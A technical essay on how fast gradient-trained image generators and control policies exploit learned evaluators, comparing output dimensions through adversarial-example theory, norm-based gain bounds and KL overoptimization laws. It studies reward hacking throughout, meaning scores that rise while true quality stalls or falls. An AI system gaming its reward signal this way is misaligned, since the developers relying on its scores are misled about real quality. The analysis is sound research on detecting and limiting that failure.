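# Output dimension and how fast learned evaluators are exploited by gradient-trained generators and policies

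## Learned evaluators, reward gradients and output size

A learned evaluator is a neural network that takes an output, such as a picture or a command to a robot's motors, and returns one number rating its quality. Developers use one when people can easily recognise quality but cannot express it as a formula, or when the real measure arrives too late or is too expensive to collect at every training step. They then train a second network to produce outputs that score well. In image generation, this network is a generator, which turns a text prompt and random noise into a picture. In robotics, it is a policy, which turns the robot's current state into an action.

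The evaluator only approximates the true quality its developers care about, which is people's actual judgement of a picture or the reward an action actually earns. Exploitation is a rise in the evaluator's score without a matching rise in true quality. Pictures contain far more numbers than robot actions do, and the linear explanation of adversarial examples, a well-known account of why neural networks make strange mistakes, suggests that exploitation should set in faster the more numbers an output contains.

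### Two kinds of evaluator, and what they miss

Evaluators for images, usually known as reward models, learn mostly from comparisons. *OneReward* (2025), a paper on image generation, sets out the standard recipe. Annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the developers fit a scoring function r to those choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the score to a probability:

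P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means that about 88% of annotators should prefer A. The choices constrain only differences in score, and only among the sort of images that annotators saw. *ImageReward* (2023), which introduced one of the first general reward models for text-to-image systems, collected 137,000 expert comparisons. That is a large dataset for human annotation, but it has fewer comparisons than a single 512 by 512 picture has colour values. The ImageReward model starts from BLIP, which had already learned to relate images to text, and many other scorers start from CLIP, a similar model from OpenAI. But the comparisons alone could not determine how the score should respond to each pixel.

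In reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error, the usual learned evaluator is a critic. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced DDPG, a widely used algorithm of this kind. Its critic, Q(s, a), predicts the total discounted reward (later rewards count for less) that follows from taking action a in state s. The critic learns from the policy's own experience, without human ratings. After each step, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The critic therefore keeps learning while the policy trains against it. Developers usually freeze an image reward model before they start training the generator, so any comparison between the two domains must account for this difference as well as output size.

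The gap between score and quality is easiest to see with images. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested scorers on 202 pairs of images, each pair containing one image with visible structural faults and one without. HPS, a popular scorer built from CLIP and human preference data, rated the clean image higher in 108 pairs, or 53%. The LAION aesthetic predictor, also based on CLIP, did so in 42%, which is worse than chance. ImageReward did best among the existing scorers, at 68%. Training a generator on HPS alone would therefore do almost nothing to discourage such faults. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on the same problem, mentions extreme colour saturation and visual noise as typical of what generators produce when they exploit a scorer.

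Most researchers call this reward hacking, though their definitions differ slightly. Hong and colleagues require true performance to get worse, while Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, require only that the score rise without a corresponding improvement in perceptual quality. The looser definition is better for studying speed, because a score can get well ahead of quality before quality starts to fall. Under either definition, a perfectly safe evaluator is probably unattainable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that, if the optimizer may choose among all policies, it can always raise the stand-in reward while lowering the true one, except in trivial cases. The paper recommends limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimization, and the second option makes it useful to know how quickly reward hacking sets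 in.

True quality is harder to measure for generated images than for policies in a simulator. In a simulator, a researcher can run the policy, add up the rewards it earns, and compare the total with the critic's prediction, as Lillicrap and colleagues did. People can't rate every image in a training run, so Kim and Sim used two other learned scorers, PickScore and ImageReward, in place of true human preference. PickScore and the scorer being optimized, HPSv2, are both adapted versions of the same CLIP-type network, so comparing their scores would not reveal a fault they share.

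### The reward gradient

Because the evaluator is a neural network, its score has a derivative with respect to every number in the output. The list of those derivatives is the reward gradient, g. If the output is a picture, g has one entry for each colour value in each pixel, and the entry records how much the score would change per unit of change in that value. Reward-gradient training uses g to adjust the generator. Write x for the output and θ for the generator's parameters, the numbers that training changes. The chain rule then gives

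∂r/∂θ = g · ∂x/∂θ, where g = ∂r/∂x.

The second factor, ∂x/∂θ, is a matrix with a row for each number in the output and a column for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which that output number changes as that parameter changes. In practice, software never builds the full matrix. The generator produces x, the evaluator scores it, and backpropagation passes the derivative of the score back through the evaluator, which gives g, and then through the generator to θ. The optimizer changes θ slightly in the direction that raises the score, and the cycle repeats with new outputs.

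Control and image generation share this equation, and formally they differ only in what the symbols stand for and how many numbers each one holds. In DDPG the output is the action, the evaluator is the critic, and Lillicrap and colleagues multiply the critic's derivative with respect to the action by the action's derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) gives the same formula and adds that the method tends to overestimate values, as it would if the policy were exploiting the critic. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, applied the formula to Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Their method, DRaFT, carries the reward gradient back through all of those steps or only the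 last few. In an appendix they also recast the image sampler as a control policy, with the half-finished picture and the prompt as the state and the network's estimate of the remaining noise as the action.

Ordinary policy-gradient reinforcement learning doesn't use g. It tries many outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so it gets only one number from each scored picture, whereas the reward gradient provides a derivative for every colour value. Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT raised scores on the LAION aesthetic predictor more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement-learning method did. That figure measures how fast the score rose, not how much of the increase was due to exploitation.

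The gradient g also describes the evaluator's response only near one particular output. Clark and colleagues tried to save computation by calculating g once for an image and reusing it on slightly altered copies. Training became unstable, and they suggest this may be because the gradient at the original was a poor guide to the gradient at the copies. This is some reason for caution about arguments that treat the evaluator as linear, since they assume that g is constant over the distance in question.

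### Why this resembles a search for adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a network gives a wrong answer. For a classifier, Kim and Sim define it as an input x + δ that the network assigns to a different class from the original picture x, where the size of the change δ is below a small limit ρ. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that finding one takes little computation. They computed the derivative of the network's error with respect to every pixel value, kept only the signs, and moved each value by a fixed small amount in the direction that increased the error. On the image classifier GoogLeNet, a shift of 0.007 per value, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the answer.

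If the evaluator's score replaces the classifier's error in that recipe, the derivative is g. Both procedures hold a trained network fixed, find the direction in input space that changes its output fastest, and move the input that way. Neither checks whether the direction means anything to a person. Kim and Sim draw the parallel explicitly and treat reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda, had pointed towards this parallel ten years earlier. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) puts it to use by training a language model to write responses that score highly but fall outside the reward model's training distribution, then collecting them as adversarial examples.

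Clark and colleagues came close to demonstrating this directly. They replaced the aesthetic scorer with an ordinary image classifier and rewarded the generator when its pictures for the prompt "mouse" were classified as "cat". The same training code then produced adversarial examples, which kept the shape of a mouse but took on cat-like textures.

Those textures were visible, though, so the resemblance to adversarial attacks is only partial. An attacker edits individual pixels within a tight limit so that the correct label cannot change. If the network's label flips, we know it has made a mistake without looking at the picture. A generator can alter pixels only through its parameters, which it also uses for every other prompt. It also has no fixed limit on how far its pictures can move unless developers impose one, for instance by penalising KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution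 of outputs has moved from where it began. Over such distances, a higher score may well reflect a better picture. Gradient ascent on an evaluator can therefore find both adversarial examples and real improvements, and the derivative alone does not distinguish them.

### How large the outputs are

The output dimension, n, is the number of values in one output as the evaluator scores it. The figures below cover the image model that much of this research uses and three standard simulated robots.

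| Output | Make-up | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Colour image from Stable Diffusion | 512 × 512 pixels × 3 colours | 786,432 |
| Colour image as a typical CLIP-based scorer reads it | 224 × 224 pixels × 3 colours | 150,528 |
| Latent behind the Stable Diffusion image | 64 × 64 positions × 4 channels | 16,384 |
| Humanoid action | 17 joint torques | 17 |
| HalfCheetah action | 6 joint torques | 6 |
| Hopper action | 3 joint torques | 3 |

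Images have three entries because the picture changes size on its way to the scorer. Stable Diffusion denoises a latent, a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder then expands the latent into pixels. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the compression shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and the latent has 4 channels, which makes it 48 times smaller than the picture. The scorer then shrinks the picture to fit its input. Clark and colleagues do not give the input size for their scorers. CLIP encoders usually take 224 by 224 pixels, but a 336 by 336 version exists and would bring the count to 338,688.

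The robot figures come from Gymnasium, a software library of standard reinforcement-learning tasks. *Hopper* is a single leg that hops, *Half Cheetah* is a flat, two-legged runner, and *Humanoid* is a walking figure with arms and legs. Humanoid also gives the policy 348 numbers about its body at each step, but these do not count towards n because they are inputs, which the policy cannot set directly. The length of an episode does not count either. Over the default 1,000 steps, a Humanoid policy outputs 17,000 numbers, slightly more than a Stable Diffusion latent holds, but the critic scores them 17 at a time.

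The image latent has more than 900 times as many dimensions as a Humanoid action, and the full image has about 46,000 times as many, while the three robots' actions differ in size by less than a factor of six. If output dimension strongly affects exploitation, comparing images with actions should show the effect far more clearly than comparing the robots with one another. But the results would also reflect every other difference between the two fields, including the use of a frozen reward model for images and a moving critic for robots.

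Earlier papers mention in passing that high dimension can cause problems. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists the high dimension of images among the things that make diffusion models hard to align, along with the cost of human feedback and the many denoising steps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that a learned reward over a high-dimensional space may be open to hacking if it has "pathologically high values along at least one dimension". This problem requires only one bad direction, and more dimensions mean more chances of having one. On the linear explanation, no single direction has to be bad, because many tiny, individually harmless changes add up. The linear explanation makes the sharper prediction, and the sizes in the table are large enough for the effect to show. If that explanation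 is right, are image outputs exploited faster than control actions, and has anyone observed this?

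## How many small changes add up to a large change in score

The linear explanation starts from how computers store pictures. Most image files keep each colour value in 8 bits, which rounds away any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a sensible classifier should give the same answer for two pictures if no value differs by more than that. They then showed that even a very simple classifier can fail to do this if the pictures have enough pixels.

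### The sum

Suppose that a score is linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in the input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

r(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker may move each number by at most ε, which is a per-coordinate budget. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker moves a number up by ε if its weight is positive and down by ε if its weight is negative. Every move then adds to the score, and the total gain is

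Δr = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. The budget ε stays the same however many numbers there are, but the gain grows in proportion to n.

For example, suppose m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the shift that changed GoogLeNet's answer. With 17 numbers, as in a Humanoid action, the score rises by about 0.001. With 150,528 numbers, as in an input image for a typical CLIP-based scorer, it rises by about 10.5. This comparison overstates the effect of dimension because it assumes that both scores have the same average weight. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in common networks, before training, the effect grows only with the square root of n.

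Random noise of the same size does far less. If a coin toss decides whether each number moves up or down by ε, the gains and losses mostly cancel, and the average change in score is zero. The typical change is

ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²),

which equals εm√n when all the weights are the same size. The attacker's change is therefore √n times as large as the typical effect of noise. For the 17 numbers that is a factor of about 4, and for the picture it is 388. So a network can seem very stable when researchers test it with noise and still respond strongly to a change of the same size in the right direction.

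This ratio also holds for some nonlinear networks. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended a result about linear classifiers from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015). They proved that random noise must be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial change to alter the label, provided the boundary between the classes doesn't curve too sharply.

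### The 2014 tests

A neural network has no single list of weights, so the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on GoogLeNet takes its signs from the derivatives of the network's error, J. They called it the fast gradient sign method:

change in x = ε · sign(∂J/∂x)

They also tried it on a model for which the linear argument is exact. Logistic regression computes a linear score and converts it into a probability, so no other change within the budget can do more damage. They trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images with 784 pixels each. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered test images and 99% of them after a step of ε = 0.25. The pattern they added was just the signs of the weights, and to a person it looks nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

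On all ten digits, with the same ε, a shallow softmax classifier (the many-class version of logistic regression) misclassified 99.9% of the images. A maxout network, a deeper model whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1.

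These steps were much larger than the rounding error of an image file. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white, though the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them easily. The networks also had no defences. When Goodfellow and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training data, the maxout network's error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on two kinds of random noise hardly helped, leaving errors of 86.2% and 90.4%, as we would expect from the cancellation argument. Defences have since improved a good deal. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on a public leaderboard gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, and 75.28% under a set of stronger attacks with a budget of 8/255.

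Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly. When they varied ε for one digit and plotted the maxout network's score for each class, the plots consisted of nearly straight segments. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points, got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. An evaluator built that way would give an optimizer little reward for moving toward unfamiliar inputs, but the deeper versions that the researchers tried were hard to train.

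### From a wrong label to a rising score

To apply the argument to a learned evaluator, replace the weights with the reward gradient g. For a small change δ in the output,

r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) + g · δ,

and the largest gain under a per-coordinate budget is about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, derived this formula for networks that rate the quality of a single photograph. They tested four such networks with one gradient-sign step, using attack settings that left most of the photographs looking much the same. The typical (root-mean-square) shift in score ranged from 16 to 48 points, where human ratings run from 0 to 100. For HyperIQA, one of the four, the rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.90 to 0.02.

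Liu and colleagues then retrained the networks with a penalty on the sum of the gradient's entries. The shift shrank in all four, falling from 19 points to 8 for HyperIQA. This is good evidence that the sum matters for learned evaluators, although the experiment did not vary the number of pixels.

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result in classifiers. The researchers trained MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. Weight decay had no consistent effect on accuracy, but it clearly affected the networks' confidence on the altered digits. The researchers describe this as a test of linearity, but weight decay mainly reduces m and needn't make a network less linear. For an evaluator, the result is still encouraging for the linear account,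 because an optimizer exploits the size of the evaluator's response.

A classifier's label changes once, when the input crosses a boundary, and an attacker gains nothing by going further, but a score can keep changing. Liu and colleagues also used an attack that searches for the best change by optimization. It moved the scores of one network, LinearityIQA, by 116 points, more than the whole range of the human ratings, but moved those of another, MANIQA, by less than 0.1. In image generation, *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes scores that keep increasing while the pictures get steadily worse. It also reports that CLIP and HPS-v2.1 give very similar scores to different pictures for the same prompt. A small score increase that doesn't reflect better quality may therefore outweigh a real difference in quality.

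Training also takes thousands of steps instead of one. Imagine following the picture that a generator makes from one fixed prompt and one fixed sample of noise. Call it x₀ before training and x_T after T steps. If each step is small, the total change in score is approximately

r(x_T) − r(x₀) ≈ Σ g(x_t) · (x_{t+1} − x_t),

with the sum running over all the steps. If g never changed, this would reduce to g(x₀) · (x_T − x₀), and the one-step formula would cover the whole of training. In practice g does change, and the software recalculates it at every step. The optimizer can therefore keep finding ways to raise the score after the original gradient has become useless, and it may end up with more or less than the linear formula predicts.

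For larger outputs to speed up exploitation in the way that the linear explanation suggests, five premises have to hold:

1. **The score is roughly linear over the move.** Otherwise the gradient at the start doesn't tell us how much the score will rise.
2. **The gradient is spread over many coordinates.** If a few entries account for most of the total, the others add very little.
3. **The optimizer can move those coordinates independently.** The formula lets every number move in its own best direction, whereas a generator has to move them all through shared parameters.
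4. **The added score is not added quality.** If the picture really improves, a rising score is what the developers wanted. Even for classifiers the source of the error is in dispute, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) attributes it to the angle of the decision boundary instead of to linearity.
5. **The limit on the move applies to each coordinate.** Under a Euclidean budget, which limits the total distance, extra coordinates don't give the optimizer extra room.

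The last three premises hold almost automatically when an attacker on a classifier edits pixels directly within a tight limit, but reward-gradient training guarantees none of them. The linearity premise is uncertain in both settings, and researchers have tested it directly.

### How far the linear approximation reaches

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, bound how much the actual gain in score from a step along the gradient can differ from the gain the gradient predicts. If the gradient changes by at most 10% of its original length anywhere within one step's length of the starting point, the actual gain is within 10% of the prediction. If the gradient can change by more than 100%, the bound no longer rules out a fall in the score.

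They used this to study networks with random weights. The numbers in the input typically have a size of about 1, so the whole input has a length of about √n. They proved that the network is nearly linear for moves much shorter than √n, and that a step of length about 1 is enough to change the sign of its output. For an input the size of the CLIP picture, √n is 388, so such a step is well within the nearly linear region. They warn that the landscape "might be very complicated" at distances comparable to √n.

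This result helps the linear explanation when the limit is on how far each number can move. Moving every number by ε covers a distance of ε√n, which is much shorter than √n whenever ε is much smaller than 1, whatever the value of n. So, at least in these random networks, each number can move about as far in a large input as in a small one before linearity fails.

The theory is about large networks, however. In simulations with one hidden layer, a single step changed the sign of the output for every input tested once the input had more than about 50 numbers and the layer had more than about 50 units. Deeper networks needed larger sizes. The robot actions in the earlier comparison have between 3 and 17 numbers, so the theory provides little evidence about them. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that the one-step method also works on random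 networks with several layers, but a trained evaluator is not a random network.

Many trained networks use ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of a huge number of regions, and its gradient changes at the borders between them. Within a region, the linear argument is exact. Petersen and Zech (2025) prove in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* that an adversarial example exists if the required step is shorter than the distance to the nearest border and doesn't change the input's true class.

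Real attacks seem to go well beyond that. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method for finding every border that a straight line crosses. They applied it to the line between an image and its gradient-sign version, which ran through many regions. It usually crossed more of them than a line in a random direction, with a median of 1.36 times as many in one comparison. These crossings matter because the gradient changed substantially along the line. On average, it differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%. They concluded that their results falsified the assumption behind the linear explanation.

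That conclusion is probably too strong. Their figure includes changes of the gradient in every direction, but only changes along the move affect the score, so the score could still rise as predicted even if the gradient changed a lot in perpendicular directions. A better test is the gap between the actual and predicted changes in score, which *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses as its measure of linearity. Still, a 250% change in the gradient is far outside the range covered by Bubeck and colleagues' bound, so the gain predicted from the starting gradient could be badly wrong.

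Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, 2024) found networks that were much closer to linear. They tested two robust classifiers, one for CIFAR-100 (3,072 input numbers) and one for ImageNet (150,528), by moving from each test image in 100 equal steps. The gradient hardly changed in random directions, while in the adversarial direction it changed only slightly with each step, but the changes accumulated. In plots for individual images, the networks' outputs usually stayed close to the straight-line prediction.

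The average change in the gradient was nearly the same for both classifiers, even though the ImageNet one had almost 50 times as many inputs. This fits the theory that the linear range per coordinate does not shrink as the number of inputs grows. But the comparison covers only one pair of networks, and the ImageNet classifier had an easier test because its budget was 4/255, compared with 8/255 for CIFAR-100.

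These two papers may disagree largely because their networks were trained differently. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same line, and *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* also reports that training against stronger attacks makes the error surface more linear. Melamed and colleagues tested only robust networks. A reward model trained only on human comparisons has not been trained to resist attacks, so its linear range is probably shorter than that of the networks they tested.

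### Why the start of training fits better than the end

Even the favourable results cover very short distances. A budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the range of a colour value. A generator that learns to produce extremely saturated pictures may push a value from the middle of the range to the end, which is 16 times as far. None of these results is evidence that a gradient remains accurate over that distance. Values that reach the end of the range also can't go any further, so fewer coordinates can still add to the score.

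Liu and colleagues' results hint at how soon the approximation gets worse in an image scorer. To save computation, they estimated the sum of the gradient's entries from the change in score when every pixel moved by a small amount h. For the DBCNN scorer, the shift under attack was 33 points without the defense. Training with h = 0.001 reduced it to 7 points, but h = 0.01 reduced it only to 19 and h = 0.1 only to 29. They attribute this to larger steps no longer representing the area around the image. At h = 1, however, the shift was 19 again, although the attack still scrambled the ranking of the images. The instability that Clark and colleagues saw when they reused gradients also suggests that the approximation soon gets worse.

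For control policies, the linear stretch may be even shorter, because the critic keeps learning during training and its gradient can change even if the policy's action does not. An action also has few coordinates, so small changes to them add up to little. If the average gradient entry were the same size in both cases, each number in a Humanoid action would have to move nearly 9,000 times as far as each number in the CLIP picture to produce the same linear gain, and motors accept only a limited range of commands. A policy can still exploit its critic without many small changes adding up, but it would need a steep gradient in a few directions or a false peak some distance away.

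Exploitation can continue without slowing down after the output leaves the linear range, because the optimizer keeps getting new gradients. But εmn no longer predicts the size of the gain or how it depends on n, so any effect of output dimension should be easiest to find early in training, while the outputs are still close to where they started.

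## What it means for exploitation to be faster

The formula εmn gives the rise in score when each number in the output changes by a given amount. This rise is much larger for a picture than for a robot action, because a picture contains many more numbers. But developers who train generators usually track training steps, calls to the evaluator or KL divergence, none of which limits how much individual pixels change. Whether high output dimension speeds up exploitation could therefore depend on which measure is used.

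### The gain under four limits

For a small move δ, the score rises by about g · δ, where g is the score's gradient. The largest possible rise depends on which moves the limit allows. A norm measures the size of a move, and the dual norm of g is the largest value of g · δ among moves of size 1. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* states the general rule that, to first order, the largest possible rise is the size limit times the dual norm of g.

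For a per-coordinate budget, the rule gives the familiar sum,

gain = ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁ is called the 1-norm of g.

A Euclidean budget limits the straight-line distance √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) to a radius ρ. Moving one number now leaves less distance for the others, so the best move spends more on the numbers with larger gradient entries. It points exactly along g, and

gain = ρ‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ = √(g₁² + … + gₙ²).

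The 1-norm is at least as large as this 2-norm and at most √n times as large. The two are equal when only one entry of the gradient is nonzero, and the 1-norm is √n times as large when all the entries have the same magnitude.

Training has no fixed radius, but each step has a size. If the optimizer takes one gradient step directly on the output, then δ = ηg, and

gain = η‖g‖₂².

This measure depends on the evaluator's units. Doubling every score doubles g, which makes the step twice as long and the gain four times as large. Under a fixed budget, the gain would only double. A real generator also updates its parameters rather than the picture itself, so the picture may move in quite a different direction from g.

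For KL divergence, suppose that the generator's outputs follow a Gaussian distribution in which every number has its own independent noise with standard deviation σ. Training shifts the mean by δ and leaves the noise alone. The KL divergence between the new and old distributions is then

KL = ‖δ‖₂² / (2σ²).

A KL budget of K therefore allows a shift of length σ√(2K), which makes it a Euclidean budget in other units. The average score rises by

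gain = σ‖g‖₂√(2K).

For a linear score, σ‖g‖₂ is the standard deviation, s, that the noise gives the scores before any training. The gain is s√(2K), so a KL of 2 raises the average score by two of these standard deviations, and a KL of 8 raises it by four. For a given KL, the output dimension can affect the gain only by changing s.

### Six numbers against 786,432

A HalfCheetah action has 6 numbers, and a Stable Diffusion picture has 786,432. If the gradient g has ‖g‖₂ = 1 in both cases and its n entries are all the same size, each entry has size 1/√n and the 1-norm is √n.

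| Limit on the move | Gain | 6 numbers | 786,432 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each number moves by at most ε = 1/255 | ε‖g‖₁ | 0.0096 | 3.48 |
| Total distance is at most ρ = 0.1 | ρ‖g‖₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One gradient step of size η = 0.1 | η‖g‖₂² | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| KL is at most K = 0.5, with σ = 0.1 | σ‖g‖₂√(2K) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under the per-coordinate limit, the picture gains about 362 times as much as the action. To match that gain, each of the six action values would have to move by 1.42, in a range of only −1 to 1. Under the other three limits, the picture and the action gain the same amount.

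The difference comes from how much total movement each limit allows. If training shifts every number by 1% of the standard deviation of its noise, the KL is n × 0.01²/2, which is 0.0003 for the action and 39 for the picture. The picture still gains 362 times as much as the action, but it uses 131,072 times as much KL.

The example also depends on holding the gradient's 2-norm at 1. If the average entry m stayed the same instead, the 2-norm would grow with √n, and larger outputs would gain more under all four limits. In an untrained network, the 2-norm is closer to constant, because developers usually start with smaller weights when a unit has more inputs. If one entry dominated each gradient, even the per-coordinate gain would be about 1/255 in both cases.

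*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* gives a reason not to hold the Euclidean budget constant. To keep the change per pixel the same size, the budget has to grow as ε√n, which also keeps the ratio between the picture and the change constant. The Euclidean gain then becomes ε√n‖g‖₂, and the factor of 362 returns. So the choice of norm matters less than whether the budget grows with the output. For human vision it probably should, since a faint change spread over a larger picture is still faint. A KL penalty or a learning rate doesn't automatically make the budget grow this way, although a developer who loosens the penalty for larger pictures would reintroduce the dependence on dimension.

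### Which limit applies where

The per-coordinate budget came from attacks on photographs, where it represents changes too small for people to notice. In their work on image-quality networks, Liu and colleagues treated ε as the tolerance of the human eye and assumed that people would give the same rating to any two pictures that differ by no more than ε. They chose the max norm for theoretical convenience.

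The premise of a small per-coordinate limit is false for reward-gradient training on images, because nothing keeps the generator within that limit. *CoRe* (2026) describes a video generator that learned from a frozen evaluator with no other restraint. The videos began to blur at around step 15, showed grid-like patterns by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. Another run added an anchor, a second training objective that pulled the generator back towards ordinary videos. Over 1,000 steps the score rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while an index of movement fell from 68 to 28 and one of image quality fell from 68 to 64. Viewers could see this damage, so a limit that kept changes invisible would have ruled it out. The number of training steps is a more useful measure of how fast an evaluator is exploited.

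The range of a control policy's motors limits each coordinate of its action, but that range is wide. A HalfCheetah action that starts in the middle of its range can change each coordinate by 1. In the worked example, it would gain up to √6, or about 2.4, which is 70% of what the picture gained from changes of 1/255. The linear formula may well fail over such a large change, but the wide range of an action could make up for much of its low dimension.

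KL is the natural measure when developers penalise it during training. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the penalty for an image generator that adds Gaussian noise at each denoising step. At each step, the penalty is the squared distance between the means predicted by the new and original models, divided by twice the variance of the noise, which is the Gaussian formula above. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) derives the same expression for diffusion models in general and sums it over the steps. Image developers who use such a penalty therefore impose a soft limit on Euclidean distance, usually measured in the latent instead of the pixels.

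KL divergence is less suited to DDPG and similar methods, in which the policy gives one action for each state. If two such policies choose different actions, the KL between them is infinite, however small the difference. A researcher could include the random noise that the algorithm adds for exploration, but the KL would then depend on the noise scale σ, which is an arbitrary setting.

We can measure the work needed to exploit an evaluator by counting steps or reward queries, meaning outputs that the evaluator scores. Image methods differ widely in how many queries they need. For policy-gradient methods, which use only the score, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the spread of scores among the starting policy's outputs again limits the speed. If v is the average variance of these scores, the time needed to raise the average reward by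 a fixed amount is at least proportional to v^(−1/3). Cutting the variance to a thousandth would make this minimum time ten times as long. The theorem concerns language models, and it applies to the true reward as well as the evaluator's score. A low-variance evaluator therefore delays both exploitation and real improvement, even if it ranks every pair of outputs correctly.

### True quality against KL

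Researchers have measured exploitation against KL most carefully in language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) started this line of work with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement to label which answer in each pair was better, then trained smaller evaluators, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimized against each smaller evaluator and tracked the large model's score as the measure of true quality.

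They used two optimizers. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and its KL is log N − (N − 1)/N. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With d standing for the square root of KL, the true score R followed two curves:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the evaluator. On the first curve, true quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with N up to 1,000, a KL of about 6, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, a KL of about 10. Larger evaluators had smaller values of β, so true quality declined later. Policy size made little difference. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

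In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The Gaussian formula gives the same pattern if the mean moves at a steady speed, because KL grows with the square of the distance moved. So within one training method, d is roughly proportional to the number of steps.

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare optimizers. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same rise and fall in quality, and they point out that a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting either the evaluator's score or true quality. This is a serious problem for comparing images with actions, because a large output can drift in many more directions without changing its score, which would make exploitation look slow per unit of KL. When they plotted true quality against the evaluator's score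 instead, the two optimizers looked much more alike.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

### Why the square root appears

The Gaussian calculation assumed a linear score, but the limit it gives is much more general. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the gain in score cannot exceed s√(2K) for any evaluator whose scores on ordinary outputs have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, where s now describes the width of those tails. No optimizer can beat this limit. For any positive number t, a standard inequality gives

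gain ≤ K/t + ts²/2.

The first term comes from the KL budget and the second from the condition on the tails. Setting t = √(2K)/s minimizes the right-hand side, which then equals s√(2K). The proof does not use gradients, linearity or the output dimension.

The limit assumes that the score distribution has well-behaved tails. For somewhat heavier tails, Mroueh adds a term proportional to K. Exploitation may also depend on outputs that ordinary sampling almost never produces. If such outputs make up one in a million of the original distribution, training can concentrate on them entirely at a KL of about 14, whatever score they receive. A researcher who estimates s from a few hundred ordinary pictures could therefore badly underestimate how far the score can rise.

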